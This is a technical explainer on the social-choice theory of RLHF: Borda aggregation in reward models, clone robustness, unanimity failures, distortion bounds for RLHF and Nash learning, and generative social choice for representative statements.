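1. The pair x and y contributes −P(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(y, x) log σ(r(y) − r(x)) to the average loss. The derivative of this with respect to r(x) is σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x, y), which is the predicted share for x minus the true share.
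2. At the minimum, these derivatives add up to zero over all opponents y. The sum of P(x, y) over opponents, which is x's Borda score, therefore equals the sum of σ(r(x) − r(y)).
3. Add 1/2 to both sides, since σ(0) = 1/2. The right-hand side is now f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all answers z, including x. The function f is the same for every answer and always increases with t, so a higher Borda score means a higher reward.

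If one answer wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as that answer's reward grows, so no finite reward minimises the loss. A small penalty on large rewards solves this without changing the order of the answers.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in a 1929 paper on ranking tournament players. He assumed the Bradley–Terry model was true. Lowell Anderson and others dropped that assumption in 2009, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to RLHF.

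Take five people who always pick the answer they prefer. Three rank ABC and two rank BCA. A beats both rivals by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner, but B has a Borda score of 7, against 6 for A and 2 for C. The fitted rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. (Only the differences matter, so C's reward can be set to zero.)

| Contest | True share for the first answer | Share predicted from the rewards |
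|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions are wrong for every pair, and the predicted winner of the first pair is wrong too, but each answer's predicted shares add up to the right total. For instance, A's two shares total 120 percent in both columns.

The last step of RLHF can magnify a small lead. If the reference policy gives the three answers equally often and τ is 1, the trained policy gives B 51 percent of the time, A 38 percent and C 11 percent. If τ is 0.1, it gives B 95 percent of the time and A only 5 percent, even though most people prefer A to B.

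### Is Borda the right rule?

Electing B is defensible here because nobody ranks it last, while two of the five people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers, and report the usual criticism that this rewards blandness. The three people who prefer A could also make it win under Borda by always choosing C over B, a tactic called burying.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned rewards rank answers in the same order as average utilities if each person's utility for an answer differs from the average only by a random deviation, and these deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. (The distribution must also be reasonably well behaved.) The condition fails when some answers matter far more to one group than to everyone else.

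Their example is an assistant that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for students from poor families. If 80 percent of users feel this way, answers that mention the grants lose four out of five comparisons and get a lower reward, even though the other 20 percent may need the grants to afford college.

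The option with the highest average utility may not get the highest reward, even when the majority agrees with average utility on every pair. Suppose the three ABC voters value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, and the two BCA voters value B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. The total utilities are 30 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C, which is the same order as the majority votes, but B still has the highest reward.

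This is because an answer's Borda score depends only on how many other answers each person likes less, so extreme utilities count for little. That hurts poor students in the example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that it can also be dangerous to cater to whoever feels most strongly.

Some developers change the voting rule, perhaps unintentionally, by taking a majority vote among several annotators on each pair and fitting the reward model to the winners. Every majority win then counts the same, whatever its margin, so the fitted rewards rank answers by their number of wins, which is Copeland's rule. In the example, A has two wins, B has one and C has none, so A gets the highest reward, which it would not have got without the majority vote. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems use majority labels in this way, treating the minority's answers as noise.

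### Copies of an answer

Suppose C is a copy of B with a clumsy sentence added. B and C are clones, because every voter places them next to each other. Without C in the data, A would have beaten B by 3 to 2, and A's reward would have been 0.41 higher than B's. With C included, B's reward is 0.31 higher than A's, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This happens because B beats C every time, while A beats C only 60 percent of the time.

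Language models produce many near-copies, because they often give the same answer in different words or in a different order. Developers can delete exact duplicates, but paraphrases are harder to find. How many versions of an answer enter the data depends on how the model writes, and people's preferences have nothing to do with it. (Chatbot leaderboards that fit the same model to users' votes are exposed to the same problem.)

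In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose a test for this. A method is robust to approximate clones if adding a sufficiently close copy of an existing answer changes the existing rewards by an arbitrarily small amount and gives the copy almost the same reward as the original. They prove that the standard method fails and that a weighted version passes.

The weighted version treats each answer as a point in space. For text, the coordinates can come from an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts get similar lists. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so near-copies split the weight of the region around them. The method multiplies the loss from each comparison by the weights of both answers. The rewards then follow a weighted Borda score, in which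 a win over another answer counts in proportion to that answer's weight.

For example, suppose that A, B and C are three quite different answers, and that the model has written A in four slightly different ways, between which people are evenly split. Without weights, each version of A wins an average of 2.7 of its five comparisons and B wins 2.6, so A overtakes B. If the four versions share one third of the weight and B and C get a third each, B leads, as it did before the copies were added.

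The repair is not guaranteed to work for the clumsy copy. The proof assumes that people's choices change only gradually with distance, so that they hardly distinguish between near-copies, but here all five people prefer B to C. B's weighted score is higher than A's exactly when C has more than a fifth of the total weight, and this can depend on which of the nearly identical texts B and C lies slightly further from A. Suppose the answers lie on a line from 0 to 1, with A at 0, B at 0.98 and C at 1. C is the nearest answer to only 1 percent of the line, so A wins. If B and C swap places, C is the nearest answer to half of the line, and B wins.

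The guarantee holds only for the similarity measure the developer has chosen. Two answers that differ by the word "not" may be close in an embedding even though annotators judge them very differently. The developer also has to decide which region of the space counts as possible answers. Halpern and colleagues observe that this approach replaces the problem of finding duplicates with that of specifying when answers count as close. The weights also favour unusual answers, some of which may be unusual only because they are nonsense.

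Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art overtook it once extra near-copies were added. With the weighted method, the averages hardly changed. Procaccia and colleagues say the test does not show how common the problem is in practice, since ordinary descriptions of Paris may not fall into such distinct categories.

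### When answers share parameters

The Borda result assumes that each answer can have any reward. A real reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates every reward from the same parameters. Changing the parameters to improve one score can therefore make another worse.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. The annotators' utilities are again weighted sums of known features, with different weights for each person, and the reward must also be a weighted sum of these features. This corresponds to a reward model in which developers train only the last layer.

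Ge and colleagues ask whether the fitted rewards meet two conditions. The first, unanimity or Pareto optimality, requires x to get a higher reward than y if everyone prefers x to y. The second, pairwise majority consistency, requires the rewards to follow the majority's preferences if those preferences form a ranking that some set of weights can produce. The Borda rule meets the first condition but not the second, as the election above shows. They prove that a linear reward model fitted with the logistic loss, or with any of a wide range of other convex losses, can fail both.

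An invented example shows how a reward model can contradict a unanimous preference. Everyone gains one unit of utility from each unit of an answer's accuracy. Each unit of length adds one unit of utility for 60 percent of people and subtracts one for the other 40 percent. Everyone always picks the answer they prefer, and the data contain three kinds of comparison.

| How the first answer differs from the second | Comparisons | Times people chose the first |
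|---|---|---|
| 1 unit longer | 1,000 | 600 |
| 3 units longer and 1 unit more accurate | 1,000 | 600 |
| 1 unit more accurate | 10 | 10 |

A split of 60 to 40 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41, so a weight of 0.41 on length would fit the first row exactly. But three units of length would then add 1.22 in the second row, and matching the split there would require a weight of −0.81 on accuracy. The ten unanimous comparisons raise that weight only to −0.55 in the best fit, which gives length a weight of 0.33. As a result, of two equally long answers, the less accurate one gets the higher reward. It would take about 40 unanimous comparisons to make the weight on accuracy positive.

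This example relies on a lack of unanimous comparisons, but Ge and colleagues prove that the failure can occur even when annotators compare every pair equally often. They start with three answers that two groups rank in opposite orders, then add a near-copy of each. Everyone prefers one of the copies to its original, but the two are so similar that ranking them correctly hardly reduces the loss. Disagreements about the other answers determine the weights, which rank the original above the copy.

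### More flexible reward models

A model that could give length a curved effect would fit the table without penalising accuracy, but more flexible models can still fail on other data. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that if the reward is a polynomial of the features, then for any fixed degree there is a set of answers and a population of three voters for which the best fit contradicts a unanimous preference. For degree 2, eight answers are enough.

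Their proof starts with two answers at the same point. It places the others so that only one polynomial of the given degree produces the rewards that minimise the loss, and this polynomial decreases in a direction that all the voters like. Moving one of the two identical answers slightly in that direction makes it better for everyone but lowers its reward. A similar argument covers neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the size of their parameters is suitably limited. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that deeper networks and transformers, the type of network behind language models, can fail in the same way.

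These theorems fix the size of the model first and then construct an election on which it fails. A larger model might handle that election. The results therefore show that no single size works for every election, but they do not suggest that large models often fail on ordinary data.

### Proposed repairs

Ge and colleagues propose replacing the loss with a voting rule. The rule chooses only among rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it gives first place to the answer with the highest possible Copeland score, then does the same for second place, and so on. The rule meets both conditions. Respect for unanimous preferences must be required explicitly because, as they prove, any linear rule that uses only the majority's preference on each pair will sometimes contradict a unanimous one. However, developers would have to give up the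 loss-based training their methods depend on.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss and change the data. Each comparison has a direction, which is the mix of features in which the two answers differ, and a length, which is the size of the difference. They prove that when at least two voters want different things, linear rewards always respect unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have the same length. Even coverage is not enough if the lengths vary, but developers can equalise them by rescaling the differences before calculating the loss. Covering every direction is harder and may require new comparisons, just as the invented example needed more pairs that differed only in accuracy.

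Even with ideal data, the rewards can violate majority consistency, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault. If 51 percent of people want one thing and 49 percent another, majority consistency requires the rewards to follow the first group completely, and to switch if two people in a hundred change sides, so a compromise may well be better.

### Evidence from real reward models

These theorems all describe idealised cases. The Borda theorem requires a reward model without limits and many judgements of every pair, but in practice an answer may appear in only one comparison. The unanimity results assume tight limits on the model. Neither set of assumptions exactly describes large reward models, which are very flexible but still share parameters between answers.

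Large groups of annotators are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy accept this, but suggest treating principles as the voters. Some developers ask for comparisons based on a few principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and one answer can easily be better than another on all of them. A reward model that ranked the better answer lower would be hard to defend.

The best evidence from real data concerns two such principles. Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but a reward model trained on both halves has no input showing which criterion applied. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, by checking whether each model gave a higher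 reward to the harmful answer or to a safe one.

| Comparisons used for training | Harmful answer gets the higher reward | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both halves of the data preferred the harmful answer far more often than the model trained on harmlessness alone, although it was much better at judging helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to Borda aggregation, in which a very helpful answer can gain enough from one half of the data to outweigh its losses in the other. But most ways of averaging two criteria would produce a compromise of this kind, so the figures are not evidence for Borda in particular. In a more direct check, the learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores, though the data were artificial and had only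 one feature. The researchers also tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

They then trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range where the training data conflict. Judging answers by the bottom of the range instead of the average reduced the share of harmful answers preferred from 32.1 to 13.4 percent in one version, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This is good evidence that disagreement hidden in the data affects real reward models and that developers can detect some of it.

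The evidence on clones is weaker because it comes from one prompt and simulated annotators, and the case for unanimity failures rests on proofs. Developers could look for unanimity failures by asking several annotators to compare the same pairs of answers and checking the order of the rewards wherever all of them agree. A wrong order would not be conclusive, since it can also occur when a reward model was trained on too few similar answers. To tell the two causes apart, developers could add comparisons of the same kinds in the same proportions. That should correct an error due to scarce data, but in the example with length and accuracy, ten times as much data would leave the weight on accuracy at −0.55.

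## How much welfare alignment methods can lose

With enough data and a flexible reward model, RLHF favours the answers with the highest Borda scores, which may not have the highest welfare. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured the possible loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment* by extending distortion from voting rules to alignment methods. They proved bounds on the distortion of RLHF and of a rival method, Nash learning from human feedback.

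### The distortion of an alignment method

In the model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer to a prompt, and picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic function and u gives that person's utilities. At β = 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3 percent of comparisons, but picks an answer worth 0.6 over one worth 0.5 in only 62 percent. Everyone has the same β, but their utilities can differ in any way. RLHF fits one set of rewards as if a single person had made all the choices.

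An alignment method receives people's comparisons, a reference policy and a KL limit, which is the largest KL divergence from the reference policy that the trained policy may have. The method's distortion is the largest possible value, over all populations, reference policies and limits, of

(highest average utility of any policy within the KL limit) ÷ (average utility of the trained policy),

assuming unlimited comparison data. The benchmark has to obey the KL limit too, so the measure does not penalise a method for missing answers that the limit rules out. With no limit, the problem is the familiar one of choosing a lottery over alternatives.

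The analysis treats each prompt separately and allows a policy to assign any probabilities to the answers, so it leaves out the mistakes a model makes when generalising from one prompt to another.

Using average utility as the goal needs its own defence. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) argues that this goal follows from widely accepted axioms, but concedes that the theorem it relies on concerns utilities for lotteries, while the paper's own utilities are for outcomes that are certain. Gölz and colleagues consider high average utility necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population.

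### The loss that no method can avoid

Suppose β is 5 and the population has two groups. For 19.9 percent of people, answer a is worth 1 and every other answer is worth 0. For the remaining 80.1 percent, a is worth 0 and every other answer is worth 0.1.

The smaller group picks answer *a* over any other 99.3 percent of the time, and the larger group does so 37.8 percent of the time. Overall, *a* wins 0.199 × 0.993 + 0.801 × 0.378 of its comparisons, which is one half. The other answers also tie with each other, because nobody values one more than another. Yet the average utility of *a* is 0.199, while that of every other answer is 0.080.

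If each person makes only one comparison, the data look like a series of fair coin tosses, whichever answer is a. Any method must give at least one answer a probability of 1/m or less, and that answer could be a. With 100 answers, the method then achieves an average utility of at most 0.081, so its distortion is at least 2.45. Adding answers and shrinking the larger group's 0.1 towards zero, while adjusting the groups' sizes to preserve the ties, raises this towards

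(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.53 at β = 5.

The formula compares how many extra votes weak and strong preferences produce per unit of utility. A person whose utility for x is z higher than for y picks x with probability σ(βz), which exceeds one half by σ(βz) − 1/2. For a tiny z, this excess is about β/4 per unit of utility, the slope of σ(βz) at z = 0. For the largest possible z, which is 1, it is σ(β) − 1/2. At β = 5 these figures are 1.25 and 0.493, so the weakest preferences produce 2.53 times as many extra votes per unit of utility as the strongest. Two alternatives can therefore tie even when one has up to 2.53 times the average utility of the other.

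Collecting several comparisons from each person could provide more information. If a person compares *a* with two other answers and makes each choice independently, they pick *a* both times with a probability of 31 percent, compared with 25 percent for any other answer. A method that tracked who made which choices could use this difference to find *a*. However, Gölz and colleagues extend the bound to every method that gives a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m, including RLHF and Nash learning. To do this, they make the other answers very slightly better, so that *a* narrowly loses to each of them.

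The bound does not grow with the number of answers. But with exact rankings and unit-sum utilities, even the best lottery has a distortion of at least √m/2 for m answers, which is 500 for a million answers. The results differ because the bound assumes noisy choices, where people who barely prefer one answer often pick the other.

### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2024 Rémi Munos and others proposed Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), partly to serve people with different preferences better. NLHF looks for a maximal lottery among the policies within the KL limit, which is a policy that no other policy within the limit beats on average in people's comparisons. It does not give each answer a reward.

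Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF's distortion equals the unavoidable minimum, with or without a KL limit. The proof is short.

1. For any person and any answers x and y, σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) − 1/2 is at most (β/4)u(x) − (σ(β) − 1/2)u(y). If the person prefers x, the logistic curve lies below its tangent at zero, so the left side is at most (β/4)(u(x) − u(y)). If they prefer y, the curve lies below the straight line that joins its points at −β and 0, so the left side is at most (σ(β) − 1/2)(u(x) − u(y)). Since β/4 is the larger coefficient, neither quantity exceeds the stated limit.
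2. Draw x from the NLHF policy and y from the permitted policy with the highest average utility. The second policy cannot beat the first on average, so the average of the left side over people and answers is at least zero.
3. The average of the right side is therefore at least zero too. This means that β/4 times the NLHF policy's average utility is at least σ(β) − 1/2 times the best permitted policy's. Dividing gives the formula above.

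The proof works for any closed set of policies that contains all mixtures of its members, so developers could replace the KL limit with some other limits on distance from the reference policy. The result also holds however they choose the pairs for comparison, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

Developers usually penalise KL divergence instead of limiting it. The guarantee then compares the trained policy only with policies that are at least as close to the reference policy. If the penalty is so heavy that training changes nothing, the guarantee holds trivially, so it doesn't help developers decide how heavy the penalty should be.

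The assumption of unlimited data is also hard to meet. With 1,000 equally common answers, the error term in Gölz and colleagues' guarantee becomes small only with well over a million people, though this is an upper bound, so fewer may be enough. Real prompts have far more than 1,000 possible answers, so developers have to predict most preferences from similar comparisons. They also cannot compute the maximal lottery exactly. Halpern and colleagues explain that training approaches it through self-play, in which the policy's answers are compared with those from its earlier versions. They add that a near-copy of an answer can affect maximal lotteries, however close it is to the original, although an exact copy does not.

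### RLHF without a KL limit

As the KL limit relaxes, RLHF outputs the Borda winner with probability approaching 1. Its distortion is then at most the square of NLHF's, or about 6.4 at β = 5. The proof applies the inequality in step 1 twice. The Borda winner wins at least half its contests against answers drawn from the data, so the average answer in the data is worth at most 2.53 times as much as the winner. The best answer's Borda score is no higher than the winner's. Together, these two facts give the squared bound.

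Nobody knows whether RLHF can be that bad, but it can be worse than NLHF. The following population, with β = 5, is adapted from an example in Gölz and colleagues' proof.

| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 15% | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 65% | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.088 |

In direct comparisons, c beats b 50.9 percent of the time, b beats a 50.2 percent of the time, and a beats c 58 percent of the time. Suppose b makes up 90 percent of the answers drawn for comparison, and a and c make up 5 percent each. Borda scores then depend mostly on how each answer does against b, so c wins, although a has three times c's utility and usually beats it. The maximal lottery uses each pair's win rate, regardless of how often the pair was compared. It selects b 88 percent of the time, a 10 percent and c 2 percent, for an average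 utility of 0.204.

The best example of this kind gives RLHF a distortion of at least 3.48 at β = 5. For large β, the lower bound is close to β, about twice the distortion of NLHF.

These results assume that developers draw the two answers in each pair independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that if developers can favour particular pairs, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for any β. The population above suggests how this can happen. Moving from b to a makes 20 percent of people slightly worse off and 15 percent much better off, so the two answers almost tie even though a has the higher average utility. A long chain of answers can repeat this pattern, with each answer slightly worse than the last for many people and much better for a few others. If almost all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, the first and last answers can receive nearly equal rewards even if their average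 utilities differ enormously.

### RLHF with a KL limit

A KL limit can make RLHF much worse even when developers draw the answers independently. Gölz and colleagues show this with an example that has three answers. The version below again uses β = 5.

| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

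Suppose that 99 percent of the answers drawn for comparison are c, and that a and b make up half a percent each. The reference policy, by contrast, gives a and b about equally often and almost never gives c.

1. Nearly every comparison that involves a or b is against c, and both usually lose. But b wins 3.6 percent of the time, thanks to the small group that loves it, while a wins only 3.2 percent.
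2. The fitted reward is therefore higher for b than for a, although people pick a over b 71 percent of the time when they compare the two directly. Such comparisons are too rare to affect the fit much.
3. The KL limit is log 2, or about 0.69. That is just enough to move from giving a and b equally often to giving one of them every time. If c is rare enough in the reference policy, no permitted policy can give it often.
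4. RLHF moves towards b, which has an average utility of 0.03. The best permitted policy gives a almost every time and achieves about 0.194, which is 6.5 times as much.

Without the KL limit, RLHF would choose c, which the comparison data correctly rank as the best answer. The limit leaves only the other two answers, and the data rank those in the wrong order. NLHF compares the permitted policies with each other, so it uses the 71 percent win rate and chooses a.

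The loss grows exponentially because people choose more consistently between c and either a or b as β rises. The majority's probability of picking a or b over c shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−β), so a smaller and smaller minority can put b ahead of a. In the proof, the minority's share is 10/(10 + e^β) and the majority values a at 1/β, which makes a worth e^β/(10β) times as much as b. This ratio is about 3 at β = 5 and 220 at β = 10, while NLHF's distortion at β = 10 is only 5.

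An upper bound on the welfare RLHF can lose is hard to prove in this setting because the size of the rewards matters as well as their order. *The Sign Estimator* points out that any two reward functions that rank the answers identically lead to the same choice if there is no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Adding a penalty may make the choices differ, since a larger difference in reward can justify a bigger move.

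### The dispute over mismatched data

In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the rewards can be. Its distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors, in what they call a representative range of KL penalties. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. For example, B is about 3 if no answer is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other.

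When the two distributions are the same, the distortion is of order β, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Gölz and colleagues had left this case open. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that diverse user preferences alone do not usually cause RLHF to fail.

The reply is consistent with the exponential example, which needs an extraordinary mismatch. In Gölz and colleagues' proof, c dominates the comparison data but has a reference probability below e^(−2e^β). At β = 5, that is less than one answer in 10^128. B therefore grows at least as fast as e^β in their example, so a distortion of order βB is exponential too.

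Such a ratio could arise with language models because a model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose another model wrote the answers in the comparison data, and each token of a 300-token answer is on average 1.5 times as likely under that model as under the reference policy. The ratio for the whole answer is then 1.5^300, and B is at least 122. The mismatch would be far smaller if all texts with the same meaning counted as one answer. This is probably closer to how a reward model treats them, but the bound counts them separately.

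The reply is therefore most reassuring when annotators compare answers generated by the reference policy, as in basic RLHF, and less so when developers reuse comparisons of another model's answers. NLHF keeps an advantage, though a smaller one, even when the distributions match, because Gölz and colleagues' lower bound of about β for ordinary RLHF still applies.

### Realistic values of β

Since utilities run from 0 to 1, β determines how often someone picks an answer worth 0 over an answer worth 1. Gölz and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that this happens 1 percent of the time. Then β is log 99, or about 4.6, and NLHF's distortion is about 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst-case guarantee. The table shows the bounds for other error rates.

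| Chance of picking the worst answer over the best | β | Distortion of NLHF | Range for the distortion of RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.55 to 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 3.15 to 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 5.15 to 11.97 |

Making people ten times less likely to err raises NLHF's distortion bound by only about 1.1. The exponential example is much more sensitive to the error rate, because e^β is roughly how many times more often people pick the best answer than the worst.

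Researchers cannot read β off pooled win rates, because these do not separate weak preferences that everyone shares from strong preferences that divide people.

β also depends on which answers are possible. If gibberish is one of them, β must be high, because people will almost never choose it over a good answer. But a high β does not by itself mean a large loss. If every serious answer is worth at least 0.8 to everyone, no serious answer can have more than 1.25 times the average utility of another. The bad cases above all involve answers that most people find almost as worthless as the worst one available. This is more plausible for a divisive moral question than for a request to fix some code.

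More fundamentally, inconsistent choices may not indicate weak preferences. If annotators always pick the shorter of two answers that they value almost equally, their choices look like strong preferences, and the guarantee no longer holds for the β that the model assumes. As β grows without limit, choices become perfectly consistent and the guarantee disappears. This agrees with the earlier result that maximal lotteries have unbounded distortion when voters submit exact rankings.

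### Utilities built from features

*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* limits distortion without relying on noise. It assumes that people rank answers exactly by utility, and that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's d features. Features and weights are non-negative, and each answer's features add up to 1, as do each person's weights. The unit-sum model is the special case with d answers that each have one feature of their own, so its lower bounds also apply here.

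This structure makes the analysis less sensitive to copies of an answer. Unlike under the unit-sum assumption, adding a copy does not change which utilities people could have for the original answers. The guarantees also depend on d rather than on the number of answers.

Plurality does not benefit, since its distortion still grows with the number of answers when there are enough voters. The paper proposes a deterministic rule that avoids this growth. The rule finds the answer with the most of each feature, then holds a plurality vote among these answers (at most d of them).

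The guarantee requires answers varied enough that, for any person's weights, some mixture of the answers has matching features. A person's largest weight is at least 1/d, so some answer on the shortlist has at least 1/d of the corresponding feature and is worth at least 1/d² to that person. The winner is the favourite of at least n/d voters, so its total utility is at least n/d³. No answer can have a total utility above n, so the distortion is at most d³. No deterministic rule can do better than order d².

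A lottery does much better, with a distortion of at most 2√d. The stable lottery rule draws from all alternatives half the time, and this version replaces that draw with a lottery whose average features are as even as possible. If those averages were all equal, everyone's expected utility would be exactly 1/d, because each person's weights add up to 1. When they can't be made equal, everyone's expected utility is still at least 1/d. With 16 features, the lottery's distortion is at most 8, while the best guarantee from a deterministic rule is between 57 and 4,096.

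Computing the lottery requires the answers' features. If only the rankings are available, another stable lottery still achieves a distortion of order d. Harmonic voting, which is nearly optimal for unit-sum utilities, has no guarantee that depends on d alone, because many copies of a bad answer can together receive most of the probability.

These bounds are not directly comparable with Gölz and colleagues'. NLHF's guarantee requires no features but depends on noise in people's choices to reveal weak preferences, while the feature-based guarantee holds even when choices are perfectly consistent. The feature-based guarantee is weak for language models, whose embeddings often have a thousand or more dimensions. With d = 1,000, it allows a distortion of about 63. Embeddings also usually contain negative numbers, so they must be converted to fit the model.

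The paper also gives polynomial-time methods for finding the answer or lottery with the lowest distortion for a particular set of rankings. Total welfare depends only on the voters' average weights, so a linear programme can search over all averages consistent with the rankings. The researchers compared these methods with other voting rules on two datasets:

- MovieLens contains 100,000 film ratings by about 1,000 people. For each number of features, the researchers fitted non-negative features to the ratings and drew 20 random samples, each with 100 voters and 25 films.
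- An opinion survey contains 100 people's ratings of five statements about abortion. The features came from a language model's embeddings of the statements, reduced to fewer dimensions.

The new methods had the lowest distortion on both datasets, and their lead appeared to grow with the number of features. This ranking is unsurprising because the methods are designed to minimise distortion. It is more informative that distortion fell as the number of features grew, even though the theoretical lower bounds rise, so the worst cases behind those bounds seem unlike these datasets. However, the experiments used ratings of films and survey statements, with utilities that fit the linear model by construction, and did not involve training a language model.

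## Representing disagreement with several answers

Some disagreements do not have to be settled, whether by maximising average utility or in another way. A summary of public opinion can contain several statements, and a chatbot can offer several answers. The aim may then be to represent people in proportion to their numbers, which is different from finding the best single outcome, since that may be a compromise that is nobody's favourite. A proportional selection may include a view that most people reject.

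### Proportional representation

Suppose 100 people choose five statements to summarise their views on a policy, and each person approves or rejects each statement. Eighty people support the policy and approve A1 to A5, five versions of the case for it. The other 20 oppose the policy and approve only B. If the summary uses the five statements with the most approvals, it consists of A1 to A5 and leaves out the views of a fifth of the group.

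A condition called justified representation rules this out. With n voters and k places, a group of at least n/k voters who all approve the same alternative deserves one of the places. A selection fails the condition if nobody in such a group approves any selected alternative. Here n/k is 20, and the 20 opponents all approve B but none of A1 to A5, so the slate fails. Replacing any one of its statements with B would satisfy the condition.

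The condition is weak in other ways. It would not protect a group of 19, so if one of the 20 opponents also approved A1, the original slate would pass even though the other 19 approved none of its answers. A slate of A1, B and three rewordings of B would also pass, giving four fifths of the places to a fifth of the people.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) strengthens the condition and extends it from approvals to ratings. Balanced justified representation requires a way of dividing people equally among the statements, so that each statement is matched with n/k people, rounded if necessary. The matching fails if, for some rating level, a group of at least n/k people all rate the same statement at or above that level but rate their own matched statements below it. The slate with four versions of B now fails, because those four must be matched with 80 people, at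 least 60 of whom support the policy and would all prefer A2. A still stronger condition would let n/k people object whenever they all prefer some other statement to their own, even if no single rating level separates the two for all of them, but sometimes no slate meets that condition.

### Statements written by a language model

In generative social choice, the alternatives are all the statements that a language model could write, rather than a list fixed before the vote as in an ordinary election. Fish and colleagues search these statements with two kinds of query. A discriminative query estimates how highly a person would rate a statement, based on what that person has written. A generative query takes a set of people and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating among them is as high as possible.

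With 100 people and five places, their greedy procedure works like this:

1. Find the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the remaining people is highest.
2. Add it to the slate, match it with the 20 people who rate it highest, and remove those people.
3. Repeat until nobody is left.

In the example, this gives the supporters four statements and the opponents one. If the queries are perfect, the procedure always achieves balanced justified representation. If any 20 people all rate some statement s at 5 or more, they are all still present at the start of the round in which the first of them leaves, so the query could have returned s. The statement it returned must therefore have a 20th-highest rating of at least 5, and everyone matched with it, including the person who left first, rates it at 5 or more. The same argument works for any other level.

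A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a single query may not be able to cover everybody. In this example, if each generative query covers at most 16 people, no procedure can guarantee even ordinary justified representation. The proof relies on a vast supply of statements that each appeal to one arbitrary set of people and nobody else, which is implausible for real opinions. Fish and colleagues show that if preferences have more structure, random samples are enough, and the sample size does not depend on the size of the population. But the sample size grows with k⁴, which is already 625 for five statements, so sampling is more useful for a country than for a town meeting.

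*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes generative social choice as the only method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation. Those guarantees assume perfect queries, so in practice they depend as much on the accuracy of real queries as on the theorem.

For a revised version of their paper, Fish and colleagues tested the procedure with OpenAI's GPT-4o in August 2024. They asked 100 US residents to describe their views on abortion and to rate how well five example statements captured them, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). GPT-4o then predicted each rating from the person's other answers. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average, and when two true ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7 percent of the time. It was worse at finding groups of like-minded people, so the researchers used a clustering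 algorithm for that and had GPT-4o write a statement for each group.

Three of the five resulting statements were pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people rated these statements and five others that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt containing all the original answers. For each slate of five, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement, choosing the assignment with the highest average rating.

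| Slate | Average rating of own statement | People captured "excellently" or "exceptionally" | People captured less than "well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy procedure | 5.31 | 84 | 1 |
| Single request | 5.15 | 78 | 3 |

The single request did nearly as well, so most of the success probably comes from GPT-4o's writing and from matching people with statements they like. The researchers also looked for groups whose members all rated a statement on the other slate at or above some level and their own statement below it. The largest such group had five people for the greedy slate and nine for the other, while a violation requires 20. That is encouraging, but a statement on neither slate might attract a larger group.

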